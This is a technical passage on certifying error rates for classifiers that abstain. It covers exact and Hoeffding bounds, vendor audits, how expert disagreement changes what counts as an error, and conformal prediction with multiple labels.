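| 10% | 10% | 100% | 0% | 49.4% | 54.5% | 98.2% (9%) |
| 10% | 20% | 100% | 76.2% | 96.9% | 98.7% | 99.4% (0%) |
| 30% | 10% | 57% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% | 59.0% (63%) |
| 30% | 20% | 83% | 0% | 43.6% | 48.1% | 83.1% (59%) |
| 50% | 10% | 24% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 26.8% (58%) |
| 50% | 20% | 45% | 0% | 2.6% | 4.3% | 45.4% (54%) |

With a 30% error rate and a 20% limit, someone who knew the distributions could answer 83% of cases, while the exact rule answered 48%. The 35-point gap comes from certifying with 200 calibration cases, and more data would close most of it. With a 50% error rate and a 10% limit, more data could raise coverage from zero to at most 24%. Higher coverage would require a better classifier or a better score.

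Some of the lost coverage comes from the Bonferroni correction rather than the bounds. The procedure was allowed to fail in up to 10% of runs but failed in none of 2,700, which suggests that it was far stricter than necessary.

### Weak scores

Zhou and Wang repeated the comparison on real detectors, using 50 random splits into calibration and test halves. One detector of AI-generated images had an AUC of 0.835, which is the probability that its score ranks a random error as riskier than a random correct case. With the exact bound, this detector answered 10.3% of images at a 20% limit and 72% at a 40% limit. The shortcut exceeded its limit in 34–52% of splits.

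The other detectors used sound to identify faulty machines and had AUCs of 0.60 to 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. Half of the 1,400 sound clips were anomalous, and accepting an anomalous clip counted as an error. At limits of 20% or below, every certified rule abstained on almost every clip. With about 700 calibration clips as candidate thresholds, the exact bound certifies a threshold only if the 40 clips ranked most reliable contain no errors, or if a longer run of top-ranked clips contains only a few. A score this close to chance almost never produces such a run when half the clips are anomalous.

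The shortcut did answer some clips, but it exceeded its limits in 20–68% of splits. The 68% came from a detector that answered an average of 3.3% of clips at a 20% limit, or about 23 clips per test set. With so few answers, some of the apparent failures are probably test-set noise. Even so, a system that answers 3% of its inputs at an unknown error rate has little advantage over one that abstains.

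A certificate can be valid but of no practical use. Before labelling more calibration cases, the developers should plot the risk-coverage curve on separate development data. If the observed risk exceeds the limit even at low coverage, more labels won't help much, and the developers should improve the score or classifier instead.

### Borrowing from a larger dataset

When a calibration set is too small, data from a related task might make up the shortfall. Basu (2026) tested this in *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction*, using a classifier that sorts requests to a digital assistant by intent, such as setting an alarm. If the classifier is confident, the assistant reuses a stored response; otherwise it passes the request to a large language model, which costs more.

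Basu compared nine ways of certifying the confidence threshold. The certificates limit the share of all requests that the classifier answers wrongly. This share is easier to limit than selective risk, so Basu's coverage figures aren't comparable with Zhou and Wang's.

Basu used 549 of the 1,102 requests in MASSIVE, the larger of the two real datasets, for calibration, and 134 of the 280 in NyayaBench v2. MASSIVE has eight intents and NyayaBench v2 has twenty. The table gives coverage on the remaining requests, with $\delta=0.1$.

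| Method | MASSIVE, 5% limit | MASSIVE, 10% limit | NyayaBench, 10% limit | NyayaBench, 20% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, Bonferroni | none | 73.8% | none | 14.4% |
| Hoeffding, fixed sequence | 51.5% | 94.0% | 3.4% | 26.0% |
| Exact, fixed sequence | 83.9% | 100% | 18.5% | 32.9% |
| Betting, fixed sequence | 83.9% | 96.0% | 18.5% | 41.1% |
| Betting with borrowed data | – | – | 18.5% | 41.1% |

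Replacing the Bonferroni correction over 100 thresholds with fixed-sequence testing reduces Hoeffding's margin on MASSIVE from 7.9 to 4.6 percentage points. In a separate test with smaller samples and a 10% error limit, the Bonferroni version certified nothing until it had 400 calibration cases, while the fixed-sequence version reached 62% coverage with 150. Basu suggests collecting about 120 cases before trying to certify that limit with Hoeffding's bound, but the exact bound could in principle certify it with 22.

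Neither betting nor the exact bound gives more coverage in every test, although Basu describes betting as the tightest method that uses no borrowed data. On MASSIVE, the exact bound gives more coverage at limits of 1% and 10%, and betting gives more at 2%. Betting also does better on NyayaBench at 20%. For right-or-wrong losses, the betting bound depends on the order of the cases as well as the number of errors, so it can be lower on a particular sample without being better in general.

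Basu also used two larger benchmarks, with simulated confidence scores. On one, with 11,250 calibration cases, the choice of bound hardly matters at a 10% limit, where coverage is 93.2% with Hoeffding and Bonferroni, 95.2% with the exact bound and 95.5% with betting. The choice still matters a great deal at a 2% limit, where coverage is 19.1% with Hoeffding and about 60% with the other two.

Basu borrows data by changing the gambler's opening assumptions. Ordinary betting starts from a guess that the classifier is wrong half the time, so the first twenty or so bets are poor. "Transfer-informed betting" starts from the error rate and variance seen on MASSIVE at the same threshold. These borrowed figures have a weight of $50/(50+t)$ after $t$ cases from the new task, so they count for half after 50 cases.

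The certificate remains valid even if the tasks are very different. Every bet is fair at the true risk as long as the gambler sets the stake before seeing the next loss. A misleading opening guess therefore reduces coverage but doesn't raise the probability of a false certificate above $\delta$.

In the experiment, borrowing data changed coverage only at the 5% error limit, where it rose from 5.5% to 6.9%, or two more requests out of 146. At the 10% limit, coverage was 18.5% with borrowed data, and the exact bound and ordinary betting reached the same figure without it. The 5.4-fold improvement Basu reports at that limit is relative to Hoeffding's bound, which gave 3.4% coverage.

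Another method in the study uses MASSIVE as a prior in a PAC-Bayes bound, and its reported coverage on NyayaBench is 3.4% at a 1% error limit. The minimum-sample formula gives reason to doubt this certificate. If the true error rate were just over 1%, the 134 calibration cases would contain no errors about 26% of the time, so even zero errors isn't enough for 90% confidence. The method can certify the 1% limit only by assuming that the two tasks have similar risks.

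### Refuting a vendor's claim

So far the developers have been trying to show that one threshold is safe. An outside auditor may instead need to disprove a vendor's claim. Suppose the vendor claims that some permitted setting of its product answers at least 90% of cases with an error rate of at most 10%, but doesn't say which setting. The auditor then has to show that every permitted setting fails, because if only one is ruled out, the vendor can point to another.

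Cieślak and Czyżewski (2026), in *The Price of Choice in Selective Prediction*, study a standard method for auditing a vendor's claim, the intersection-union test. For each permitted setting, the auditor computes an exact upper bound on coverage and an exact lower bound on risk. A setting fails if its coverage bound is below the required minimum or its risk bound is above the limit. The auditor rejects the vendor's claim only if every setting fails.

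Take an audit of 1,000 cases and three permitted thresholds, with each bound allowed a 2.5% chance of being wrong:

| Threshold | Answered | Errors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 950 | 133 (14.0%) | Fails: risk is at least about 12% |
| Middle | 900 | 105 (11.7%) | Survives: risk could be just under 10% |
| Strict | 820 | 66 (8.0%) | Fails: coverage is at most about 84% |

No threshold met the standard in the sample, but the auditor can't reject the claim because the middle threshold might meet it in the population. The vendor hasn't proved the claim either, because the upper bound on the middle threshold's risk is well above 10%, too high to certify it.

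The test needs no correction for the number of settings. If the vendor's claim is true, at least one setting meets the standard, and the auditor can wrongly reject the claim only if one of that setting's two bounds is wrong. The chance of this is at most 5%, however many other settings there are. By contrast, when developers search for a threshold to certify, every unsafe threshold is another chance to make a mistake.

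The intersection-union test can give a much stronger bound than a Bonferroni correction. Cieślak and Czyżewski audited an image classifier on 5,000 photographs, considering about two billion permitted rules. Using the intersection-union test, they showed with 95% confidence that no rule covering at least 90% of cases had a risk below 17.7%. With a Bonferroni correction, they could only rule out risks below 14.1%.

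A longer menu does make a false claim harder to refute, because there are more settings that might look acceptable by luck. Cieślak and Czyżewski derive how the required number of labelled cases, $N$, grows:

$$N\asymp\frac{K(1-\kappa)}{\kappa\gamma^2}.$$

The sign $\asymp$ means that the two sides are equal up to constant and logarithmic factors. $K$ is the largest number of separate score intervals in which a permitted rule may answer; an ordinary threshold uses one. $\kappa$ is the minimum coverage in the claim. The claim is false by a margin $\gamma$, meaning that every permitted rule with coverage of at least $\kappa-\gamma$ has a true risk of at least $\alpha+\gamma$.

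The law holds when $K$ is large and $\gamma$ is at most a small constant times $\min(\kappa,1-\kappa)/\ln K$, with the coverage floor fixed strictly between 0 and 1 and the risk limit bounded away from 0 and 1. Under these conditions, no valid audit can improve on the intersection-union test by more than logarithmic factors in the worst case, even if the auditor knows the score distribution.

The factor $(1-\kappa)/\kappa$ reflects how much freedom the vendor has. If the vendor must answer at least 90% of cases, permitted rules can differ only in which tenth or so they leave unanswered. With a 50% minimum, they can differ in which half they leave unanswered, so the auditor needs more data to rule out a lucky choice of rule. The simulations below show this effect for rules with a true risk of 14% and a claimed risk of 10%. Each entry is the audit size at which the false claim was detected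 80% of the time.

| Intervals allowed ($K$) | $\kappa=50\%$ | $\kappa=70\%$ | $\kappa=90\%$ | $\kappa=95\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,958 | 1,070 | 755 | 656 |
| 4 | 4,414 | 2,737 | 1,316 | 977 |
| 16 | 7,389 | 3,921 | 1,580 | 1,024 |

The law fits these figures only loosely. Going from one interval to four requires 7.7 times as many extra cases at 50% coverage as at 95%, whereas the factor $(1-\kappa)/\kappa$ alone would give a ratio of 19. Cieślak and Czyżewski attribute most of the difference to a logarithmic factor. An auditor who needs a sample size should simulate the planned audit rather than use the formula.

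They also looked at vision-language models that grade outputs on a five-point scale, counting a grade as an error if it was more than one point from the human grade. The permitted settings were six confidence rules, and the claim was that one of them kept at least 60% of the grades while staying within a given error limit.

For some limits, no rule met the claim, but each case, taken alone, had the same distribution as one drawn from a mixture of hypothetical populations in which some rule did. The auditor can't tell the real population from the mixture there by looking at cases one at a time, and has to find patterns across many cases. The researchers measured the width of this range of limits on repeated splits of the data, then checked whether the midpoint from one sample fell within the range in another.

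With the grading model LLaVA-Critic-7B, the range had a median width of 4.97 percentage points on the MLLM-Judge dataset, and the midpoint held up in all ten splits. On Polaris, where each human grade is an average from at least three annotators, the median width was 0.33 points and the midpoint held up in three of ten splits. The effect was present in every sample, so noise in a single annotator's grades can't be the whole explanation. It is unclear how much of the reduction comes from averaging the annotators, because the model was also much more accurate on Polaris.

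## When experts disagree, what counts as an error?

The certificates described so far count errors against a reference label. In the surgical study, that label came from three experts, and a different three might have voted the other way. So whether an answer counts as an error can depend on which label the developers use.

Xiang and colleagues handle disagreement by imagining that every expert in the pool rates each video. A video's expert share is the fraction who would say that the view was achieved. Nobody observes this share, because only three of the twenty experts rate each video. The researchers assume that the share depends only on the video and that the three raters are drawn at random from the pool. They admit that this is an idealization, since an automated system assigned the raters and the dataset's description doesn't say that it assigned them at random.

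### Four reference labels

Suppose there are two possible labels, and let $q$ be the expert share for the classifier's answer, meaning the fraction of experts in the pool who would agree with it. Developers can count errors against four references.

| Reference label | Selective risk | A use that calls for it |
|---|---|---|
| Vote of a panel of three | $E[1-3q^2+2q^3\mid\text{answered}]$ | Predicting how often an audit by such a panel would overturn the system |
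| Majority of the whole pool | $P(q<\tfrac12\mid\text{answered})$ | Applying the profession's prevailing standard |
| One randomly chosen expert | $E[1-q\mid\text{answered}]$ | Predicting how often the doctor on duty would disagree |
| Underlying fact $T$ | $P(f(X)\ne T\mid\text{answered})$ | Detecting a disease that a biopsy can confirm |

The panel supports the answer if all three experts agree with it, which has probability $q^3$, or if exactly two do, which has probability $3q^2(1-q)$. The total probability is $3q^2-2q^3$. The formula treats the votes as independent, which is accurate for a large pool.

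The risk against the underlying fact can't be written as a formula in $q$, because experts are sometimes wrong about the fact and can all make the same mistake, for instance when a tumour doesn't show on a scan. A later section covers what is needed to turn a bound against votes into a bound against the truth. In gallbladder surgery, the outcome that ultimately matters is bile duct injury, but Xiang and colleagues point out that it is rare and that no dataset for this task records it.

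Even "the panel's vote" needs a definition, because the surgical experts vote on each criterion separately. If one expert marks all three criteria, another marks only the first two, and the last marks only the third, every criterion has a majority. The view then counts as achieved, even though only one expert judged that it was. This happens in 11 of the 146 training videos in which exactly one expert marked all three criteria.

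### One answer, three error probabilities

If 80% of the expert pool supports the classifier's answer, the answer matches the pool majority, so its error probability against that reference is 0. The majority of a fresh panel of three would reject it with probability $1-(3\times0.8^2-2\times0.8^3)=0.104$, and one randomly chosen expert would reject it with probability 0.2. If the pool has only twenty experts, sixteen of whom agree, the panel's rejection probability is slightly lower, at 0.088.

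| Experts who support the answer | Error against pool majority | Error against a panel of three | Error against one expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 0.028 | 0.1 |
| 80% | 0 | 0.104 | 0.2 |
| 60% | 0 | 0.352 | 0.4 |
| 40% | 1 | 0.648 | 0.6 |
| 20% | 1 | 0.896 | 0.8 |

The pool majority is the most lenient reference when the classifier sides with most experts and the harshest when it doesn't.

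The same threshold can therefore have three different certificates. Suppose that 80% of the expert pool supports the classifier's answer on every case above a threshold fixed in advance, and that the calibration set contains 200 such cases. The developers would find no errors against the pool majority, about 21 against panels of three and about 40 against single experts. With $\delta=0.1$, the exact binomial bounds on the error rate are about 1%, 14% and 24%. The lowest bound also requires the most labeling, because the developers must find out what most of the pool thinks about every case.

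### Voted labels and aggregated opinions

Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, distinguish two ways to turn several opinions into a distribution over labels. If 40 of 50 annotators call a small photograph a cat and 10 call it a dog, the voted distribution puts all its weight on "cat". The aggregated distribution puts 80% on "cat" and 20% on "dog", so drawing a label from it amounts to asking one of the annotators at random. A large panel's voted label almost always matches the majority opinion in the pool it is drawn from, but a three-person panel's label depends partly on who is chosen. Here, two separate panels of three would contradict each other 19% of the time.

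An error guarantee applies only to the distribution that the calibration labels came from. It requires the cases and their labels to be exchangeable together, so a future case's label must be the one that the same process would have produced. If the developers count errors against the majority vote of three experts, the binomial bound limits only how often the classifier contradicts such a vote.

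Stutz and colleagues measured the difference with a classifier that chooses among 419 skin conditions. They calibrated its prediction sets on the voted labels, with a coverage target of 73%. The sets met that target for voted labels but contained only 62% of the aggregated weight on average. Some left out conditions that the dermatologists had considered plausible.

The aggregated distribution also depends on the choice of formula. The dermatologists had ranked the plausible conditions, and the researchers weighted each condition by one divided by its rank. After normalization, a doctor who puts eczema first and psoriasis second contributes weights of 2/3 and 1/3. *CROWD-CALIBRATOR* (Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2024) uses a different formula for hate speech, which gives the label "hate" a weight of 73% when three of five annotators (60%) choose it. Stutz and colleagues acknowledge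 that their guarantee holds for the chosen distribution and not for the true one, from which no one observes labels.

### More votes or more evidence

Adding experts to a panel makes its vote a better guide to the pool majority. If 80% of the pool supports an answer, the chance that the panel rejects it falls from 10.4% with three experts to 5.8% with five and 1.2% with eleven. A larger panel doesn't change the share of the pool that supports the answer, so a single expert still disagrees with it 20% of the time. Changing that share requires new evidence about the case, such as a second scan.

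Stutz and colleagues, citing Schaekermann and others, call some disagreement "irresolvable", meaning that further annotation would probably not reduce it. In the ChaosNLI dataset, 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, and *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) puts their average agreement at about 67%. Extra annotators would only measure that split more precisely.

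If a biopsy would settle the disagreement, the natural target is the underlying fact, and an abstention gives the clinic a reason to order the biopsy. But two surgeons may watch the same clear video and disagree about how much fat must be gone before the view counts as achieved. More footage won't settle this, because they are applying different standards. The developers then have to choose whether to measure errors against the prevailing standard or individual opinion. They can't tell from the votes alone which kind of disagreement they have, because either kind can produce a two-to-one split.

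### The debate over majority labels

Xiang and colleagues keep the panel majority as their reference, "as clinical audit would". Their system is meant to catch operations in which the surgeon believes the view has been achieved but experts would disagree, so they judge it against a panel's verdict. They anticipate the objection that three votes are noisy and that a system may be marked wrong when it agrees with most of the expert pool. They reply that the panel is independent of the system, so the measured error rate is the probability that an independent panel would overturn a confirmation.

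It is harder to establish how often the panel and the pool differ. Under the researchers' model of the votes, 77% of the disputed videos have an expert share below one half, so the pool would also say that the view was not achieved in most of them. Without the model, the votes are compatible with any figure from 38% to 100%. This uncertainty does not affect the audit argument, which concerns panels, but it would undermine a claim about what most surgeons think.

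Other researchers object to reducing the votes to a majority at all, and Tao and colleagues summarize several of their arguments. Aroyo and Welty argue that disagreement carries information about how hard a case is, which a majority vote discards. Plank describes how models trained on majority labels acquire a bias against minority perspectives. Baan and colleagues argue that the usual measure of whether confidence matches accuracy is ill-defined when annotators genuinely disagree, because there is no unique correct label to measure against.

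Khurana and colleagues apply this view to abstention. For subjective tasks such as hate speech detection, they want a system to answer when people largely agree and abstain when they don't. They still report accuracy, but treat each label as one sample from the crowd's opinions.

Whether a certificate encourages abstaining on disputed cases depends on the reference used to define an error. Suppose 55% of experts support the classifier's answer. The answer is correct if the reference is the pool's majority label, so abstaining would only lower coverage. If the reference is one randomly chosen expert, the same answer has a 45% chance of being an error, and a strict limit pushes the system to abstain on such cases. Some limits are also unattainable with this second reference, because an answer can agree with at most the larger share of experts. If experts split 80 to 20 on every case, even a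 perfect predictor of the majority has a risk of 20% at any coverage, and no valid procedure could reliably certify a limit of 10%.

A third position is that the expert's label is the truth. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) uses this definition in a method for labelling large datasets cheaply. An AI model labels the items on which it is confident and experts label the rest. The method guarantees that the share of wrong labels in the finished dataset stays within a limit, where a wrong label is one that differs from the label the expert gave or would have given. In one test, the language model GPT-4o labelled news articles as left, right or centre. On its own, it differed from the expert labels on 37.7% of articles. With a limit of 5%, the method sent about 86% of the articles to experts, and the error was at most 4.1% in 95% of runs.

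Treating an expert's label as correct makes sense for researchers who would otherwise have paid experts to label everything and used the results without question. But it doesn't support a claim that 95% of the labels are true. Items labelled by an expert count as error-free by definition, even though where experts split 80 to 20, a second expert would give a different label 32% of the time.

Candès and colleagues give an example in which the "experts" are laboratory experiments that determine protein structures. Two experimental structures of the same protein typically differ by about 0.36 on the study's error scale. The strictest limit they tested was also 0.36, and at that limit predicted structures could replace about a fifth of the experiments. A stricter limit would require predictions to match experiments more closely than experiments typically match each other.

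The assumption of a single true label suits some tasks much better than others. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that certifies machine-made labels for several kinds of task, and it defines correctness separately for each. For a mathematics problem, it means a correct solution, which can be checked against an answer key. For tasks that involve human preferences, it means an output that people prefer, so the reference answers are themselves a collection of opinions.

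### Confidence scores tuned to majority labels

A certificate depends only on the order of the confidence scores, but users often read a score as a probability. Scores are calibrated if, for example, answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Neural networks are often overconfident. A common remedy is temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw outputs by a number $T$ before converting them to probabilities. A $T$ above 1 lowers the confidence. Developers choose the $T$ that makes the probabilities best fit a set of labelled cases, whose labels are usually majority votes.

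Tao and colleagues show why this makes scores overconfident against individual experts. Suppose a share $q$ of the experts backs the majority answer and the system gives that answer a confidence of $p$. The fitting procedure minimizes a loss of $-\ln p$ when the label matches the answer and $-\ln(1-p)$ when it doesn't. Averaged over individual experts, the loss is

$$-q\ln p-(1-q)\ln(1-p),$$

which is lowest at $p=q$. With majority labels the label always matches, so the loss is just $-\ln p$ and keeps falling as $p$ approaches 1. A case with 70% support pulls the confidence toward 70% under individual labels and toward 100% under majority labels. Since one value of $T$ has to serve every case, the contested cases make it too low overall.

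In a small simulation that included a group of cases whose labels were split 70 to 30, temperature scaling on majority labels reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 3.3% to 1.1% when measured against majority labels, but increased it from 6.3% to 9.6% when measured against individual labels. Developers who checked only against majority labels would have concluded that the confidence scores had improved.

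The next table gives the same gap on larger datasets, always measured against the label of one randomly drawn annotator. Tao and colleagues call this the "true label", though it is only that annotator's opinion.

| Dataset and network | No correction | $T$ fitted to majority labels | $T$ fitted to all opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H photographs, ResNet-50 | 4.97% | 4.29% | 1.51% |
| ChaosNLI sentence pairs, RoBERTa-Large | 27.79% | 10.55% | 3.22% |
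| ISIC 2019 skin lesions, EfficientNet-B4 | 25.87% | 18.72% | 9.76% |

CIFAR-10H has about 51 human labels for each image. The skin-lesion result is weaker evidence because the researchers simulated the dermatologists' labels. The simulated disagreement depends only on the type of lesion, whereas real doctors would also find some images of each type harder than others.

A more flexible correction doesn't solve the problem. When Tao and colleagues replaced the single temperature with a full matrix of adjustments, still fitted to majority labels, the gap grew slightly on all three datasets in the table. The next section covers methods that fit the scores to every expert's label.

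Scores tuned to majority labels can accurately estimate the chance that an answer matches the majority, which is enough if the certificate counts errors against the majority label. Developers who skip certification and answer whenever the score exceeds 90% can expect more than 10% of individual experts to disagree on contested cases. A certificate against individual experts would stay valid with these scores because it counts errors using those experts' labels. But if cases with 70% expert support score as high as unanimous ones, no threshold can separate them, and the system may have to abstain on both.

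## How can every expert's label be used in training and calibration?

An error certificate remains valid even if the classifier was trained on disputed labels. The bound holds for any classifier, even one trained on random labels, as long as the calibration cases are separate from the training cases and come from the deployment population. Training labels do affect how well the confidence score ranks cases, and therefore how many cases the system can answer within its error limit.

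### Majority votes or vote fractions in training

Developers who have several labels per case can train on the majority label or on the vote fractions. With vote fractions, a case that two of three experts call positive has a training target of 67%. A network trained on these targets with the logarithmic loss from the previous section learns to estimate the share of experts who would call a case positive.

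Suppose that all experts support the classifier's answer on 600 of 1,000 cases, and only 70% support it on the other 400. If the panels are large, the majority label matches the classifier's answer in both groups, so a network trained on majority labels may give both groups the same scores. A randomly chosen expert would then reject 12% of the answers at any threshold, and the developers could not certify a limit of 10%. A score that ranks the unanimous cases first would let the system answer 900 cases within that limit. If the reference is the pool majority, neither system makes any errors and the choice of training labels doesn't matter.

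Majority labels retain more information when panels are small. When 70% of the expert pool supports an answer, the majority of a three-person panel supports it 78% of the time, so similar cases receive conflicting labels and the network can learn that they are disputed. The majority is more likely to support an answer when a larger share of the pool does, so with unlimited data, a network trained on three-person majority labels would rank cases in the same order as one trained on vote fractions. However, it needs about 1.5 times as many similar cases to estimate an expert share of 70% equally well, and about three times as many for a share of 90%.

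Rabanser and Papernot offer a way to locate the loss. They bound the gap between a selective classifier's accuracy and that of the ideal ranking by a sum of five terms:

$$\text{gap}\le\varepsilon_{\text{Bayes}}+\varepsilon_{\text{approx}}+\varepsilon_{\text{rank}}+\varepsilon_{\text{stat}}+\varepsilon_{\text{misc}}.$$

The terms stand for ambiguity in the reference labels, a classifier that falls short of the best possible rule, poor ranking, sampling noise, and everything else, such as a change of population. The ranking term compares the cases that the system answers with the best set of the same size:

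$$\varepsilon_{\text{rank}}=P(\text{right}\mid\text{best set})-P(\text{right}\mid\text{answered set}).$$

In the example above, at 60% coverage, the best set contains only unanimous cases and has an accuracy of 100%. The score that mixes the two groups reaches 88%, so its ranking term is 12 points. Training labels influence the ranking and approximation terms. They also influence the ambiguity term, because it is an average over the answered cases. The ambiguity term is 12 points for the score that mixes the two groups and zero for a score that ranks the unanimous cases first. Only the ambiguity of each case is independent of the training labels.

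The inequality can fail as printed, so the sum is safer to read as a list of causes than as a strict limit on the accuracy gap. For example, suppose 80% of the labels for every input are "no" and a classifier always answers "yes". At 20% coverage, its accuracy is 80 points below the ideal, but the ambiguity, approximation and ranking terms add up to only 20 points. The formula for the approximation term leaves out wrong "yes" answers.

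Rabanser and Papernot also took a network already trained on CIFAR-10 and tested it on the images whose human labels disagreed most. Its accuracy was lower across coverage levels, which shows that disputed images are hard to classify. The test doesn't measure the effect of training on disputed labels. In separate experiments on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling made the confidence scores more accurate but barely improved the ranking of predictions. Averaging five independently trained networks improved the ranking the most.

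Khurana and colleagues compared the two kinds of training labels directly in 2024. They trained the language model RoBERTa-large on about 42,000 social media posts, each labelled for hate speech by one to five people. Training on vote distributions made the confidence scores slightly more accurate and left classification performance about the same. As a basis for abstaining, however, the resulting scores were no better:

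| Accuracy required | Coverage, trained on majority labels | Coverage, trained on vote distributions |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 87.6% | 88.0% |
| 90% | 69.3% | 67.7% |
| 95% | 48.4% | 32.4% |

This result may not hold for other data. Each post had so few votes that they provided little extra information to learn from, and the formula that turned votes into targets used only the margin between the labels. As a result, a post with a single vote had the same target, 73%, as a post with a three-to-two split.

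### Abstaining when the crowd is split

Because vote distributions from a few annotators helped so little, Khurana and colleagues estimated the crowd's opinion separately. Their system, CROWD-CALIBRATOR, has a base model trained on majority labels and a crowd estimator that predicts how people would divide on a text. The system answers when the base model's distribution is close to the estimator's and abstains when they are far apart. Most versions also penalize uncertainty in the base model, because the two distributions may be close when both are evenly split.

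For hate speech, the researchers trained a small network for each of 24 annotators who had labelled more than 2,000 posts, then combined the networks' predictions. For ChaosNLI, which has 100 opinions per sentence pair, they trained one network to predict the distribution of opinions directly.

CROWD-CALIBRATOR gave its better result on the richer data, ChaosNLI. On 312 test pairs, the base model answered 8.5% at 90% accuracy when its own confidence was used to select them, while one version of CROWD-CALIBRATOR answered 35.6%. At 80% accuracy, coverage rose from 62% to 76%. On the main hate speech test set, the method had no overall advantage. It did better on three other hate speech datasets, but the researchers reported results for the annotator groups that worked best on each one, so a new user should expect smaller gains.

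None of these results has a certified error guarantee, because Khurana and colleagues took coverage directly from the test-set curve. Developers could still use the distance as a confidence score in any of the certification procedures described earlier, as long as they train the crowd estimator on cases outside the calibration set.

### Counting each vote in calibration

In calibration, the simplest way to use every expert's label is to allow partial errors. If $m$ experts label case $i$ and $r_i$ of them reject the classifier's answer, the loss on that case is

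$$L_i=\frac{r_i}{m}.$$

The loss on an answer is the fraction of the case's experts who reject it, so an answer that one of five experts rejects has a loss of 0.2. If the experts are a random sample from the pool, the expected loss on a case is $1-q$, where $q$ is the share of the pool that agrees with the answer. The average loss over answered cases therefore estimates the selective risk measured against one randomly chosen expert. This works with any number of experts per case, even one.

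The number of experts must not depend on how they vote. Many clinics ask for a third opinion only when two doctors disagree. If 80% of the expert pool supports an answer, the expected loss should be 20%, but under this rule the fraction of experts who reject it averages 16.8%. Counting only the original two votes removes the bias.

The choice of experts also determines whose judgments the bound covers. If the same five doctors label every calibration case, the certificate bounds the average rate at which those five would reject an answer. All five may be stricter or more lenient than their colleagues, and having them label more cases would not reveal it.

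For a threshold fixed in advance, the developers can apply Hoeffding's bound or the betting bound to the losses $L_i$ of the answered cases. To search over thresholds, they can use the same bounds in Learn then Test. To use the exact binomial bound, they would have to draw one vote at random from each case and ignore the rest. They would have to do this only once, because repeating the draw until a threshold passes would invalidate the certificate.

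### Why 1,000 votes are not 1,000 trials

If five experts label each of 200 cases, the developers have 1,000 votes. The binomial formula assumes independent trials, but votes on the same case are not independent. If one expert rejects an answer, the others are more likely to reject it too.

Let $\rho$ be the correlation between two experts' votes on the same case, and $\sigma^2$ the variance of a single vote. The variance of the average of $m$ votes on one case is

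$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)\rho\bigr].$$

The factor in brackets is called the design effect. It equals 1 when the votes are independent. With five votes per case and a correlation of 0.5, it is $1+4\times0.5=3$, so the average of the 1,000 votes is about as precise as the average of 333 independent ones.

Adding more experts per case soon stops helping. With the same correlation, 20 votes on each of the 200 cases are worth about 381 independent votes, and no number of experts can raise that above 400. One vote on each of 1,000 different cases would be worth 1,000 independent votes. When votes are the main expense and new cases are easy to find, the developers should spread the votes over more cases.

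Ignoring the correlation makes false certificates more common. Suppose the true risk is just over 10%, and the developers test a 10% limit with $\delta=0.1$. If they treat the votes as 1,000 independent trials, the exact bound certifies the limit when at most 87 votes are rejections. With a correlation of 0.5, roughly 23% of calibration sets meet this condition, more than twice the permitted rate.

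Entering 333 trials in the binomial formula wouldn't produce a valid certificate either, because the developers have to estimate the correlation and an average of correlated votes isn't binomial. The valid approach is to treat each case as one observation with a fractional loss. With 200 answered cases and $\delta=0.1$, the margin in Hoeffding's bound is then 7.6 percentage points whether each case has one vote or five. The betting bound can be tighter with five votes, because they reduce the variance of each case's loss by 40% in this example.

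### Monte Carlo conformal prediction

Conformal prediction has the same difficulty with repeated labels. An ordinary conformal method compares a new case's score with one score per calibration case and assumes that all these scores are exchangeable. If each calibration case appears five times and the new case once, that assumption no longer holds.

Stutz and colleagues addressed this in 2023 with Monte Carlo conformal prediction. Write $s(x,y)$ for the probability that the network assigns to label $y$ on input $x$. The method has four steps:

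1. Turn the experts' opinions on each of the $n$ calibration cases into a distribution over labels, such as the vote fractions.
2. Draw $m$ labels for each case from its distribution. The $j$-th draws from all the cases, $Y_1^j,\dots,Y_n^j$, form the $j$-th calibration set.
3. For a new case $X$ and each candidate label $y$, compute a p-value from each calibration set:

$$p_j(y)=\frac{1+\#\{i:\ s(X_i,Y_i^j)\le s(X,y)\}}{n+1}.$$

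4. Average the $m$ p-values, and include $y$ in the prediction set if the average is above $\alpha$.

A small p-value means the label fits the new case worse than the drawn labels fit nearly all the calibration cases. If three calibration sets give a label p-values of 0.06, 0.12 and 0.15, the average is 0.11 and the label stays in the set at $\alpha=10\%$. With only the first draw, it would have been left out. Averaging makes the result depend less on which labels were drawn.

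Each calibration set contains one label per case and is exchangeable with the new case, so each p-value is valid. With one calibration set ($m=1$), the method is ordinary conformal prediction, and set coverage is at least $1-\alpha$. For larger $m$, Stutz and colleagues can guarantee only $1-2\alpha$, because an average of dependent p-values isn't necessarily a valid p-value.

A short argument shows where the 2 comes from. Consider the function $h(p)=\max(0,\,2-p/\alpha)$. It is at least 1 whenever $p\le\alpha$, so the probability that the average p-value is at most $\alpha$ cannot exceed the expected value of $h$ at the average. Since $h$ is convex, its value at the average is at most the average of its values at the separate p-values. For a p-value distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, the expected value of $h$ is

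$$\int_0^{2\alpha}\Bigl(2-\frac{p}{\alpha}\Bigr)\,dp=2\alpha.$$

The label is therefore missing from the set with probability at most $2\alpha$. At $\alpha=10\%$, this guarantees at least 80% coverage, although average coverage in Stutz and colleagues' experiments stayed close to $1-\alpha$.

They also give a variant that recovers almost the full guarantee. It computes averaged p-values from one part of the calibration set, then uses the remaining $k$ cases to estimate how such averages are distributed. With a safety margin of $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2k)}$ for the error in that estimate, set coverage is at least $(1-\alpha)(1-\delta)$ if the cases are independent. The margin can be large. With $k=500$ and $\delta=0.01$ it is 7.3 percentage points, so at $\alpha=10\%$ the method leaves out a label only if its averaged p-value is among the lowest 2.7% or so.

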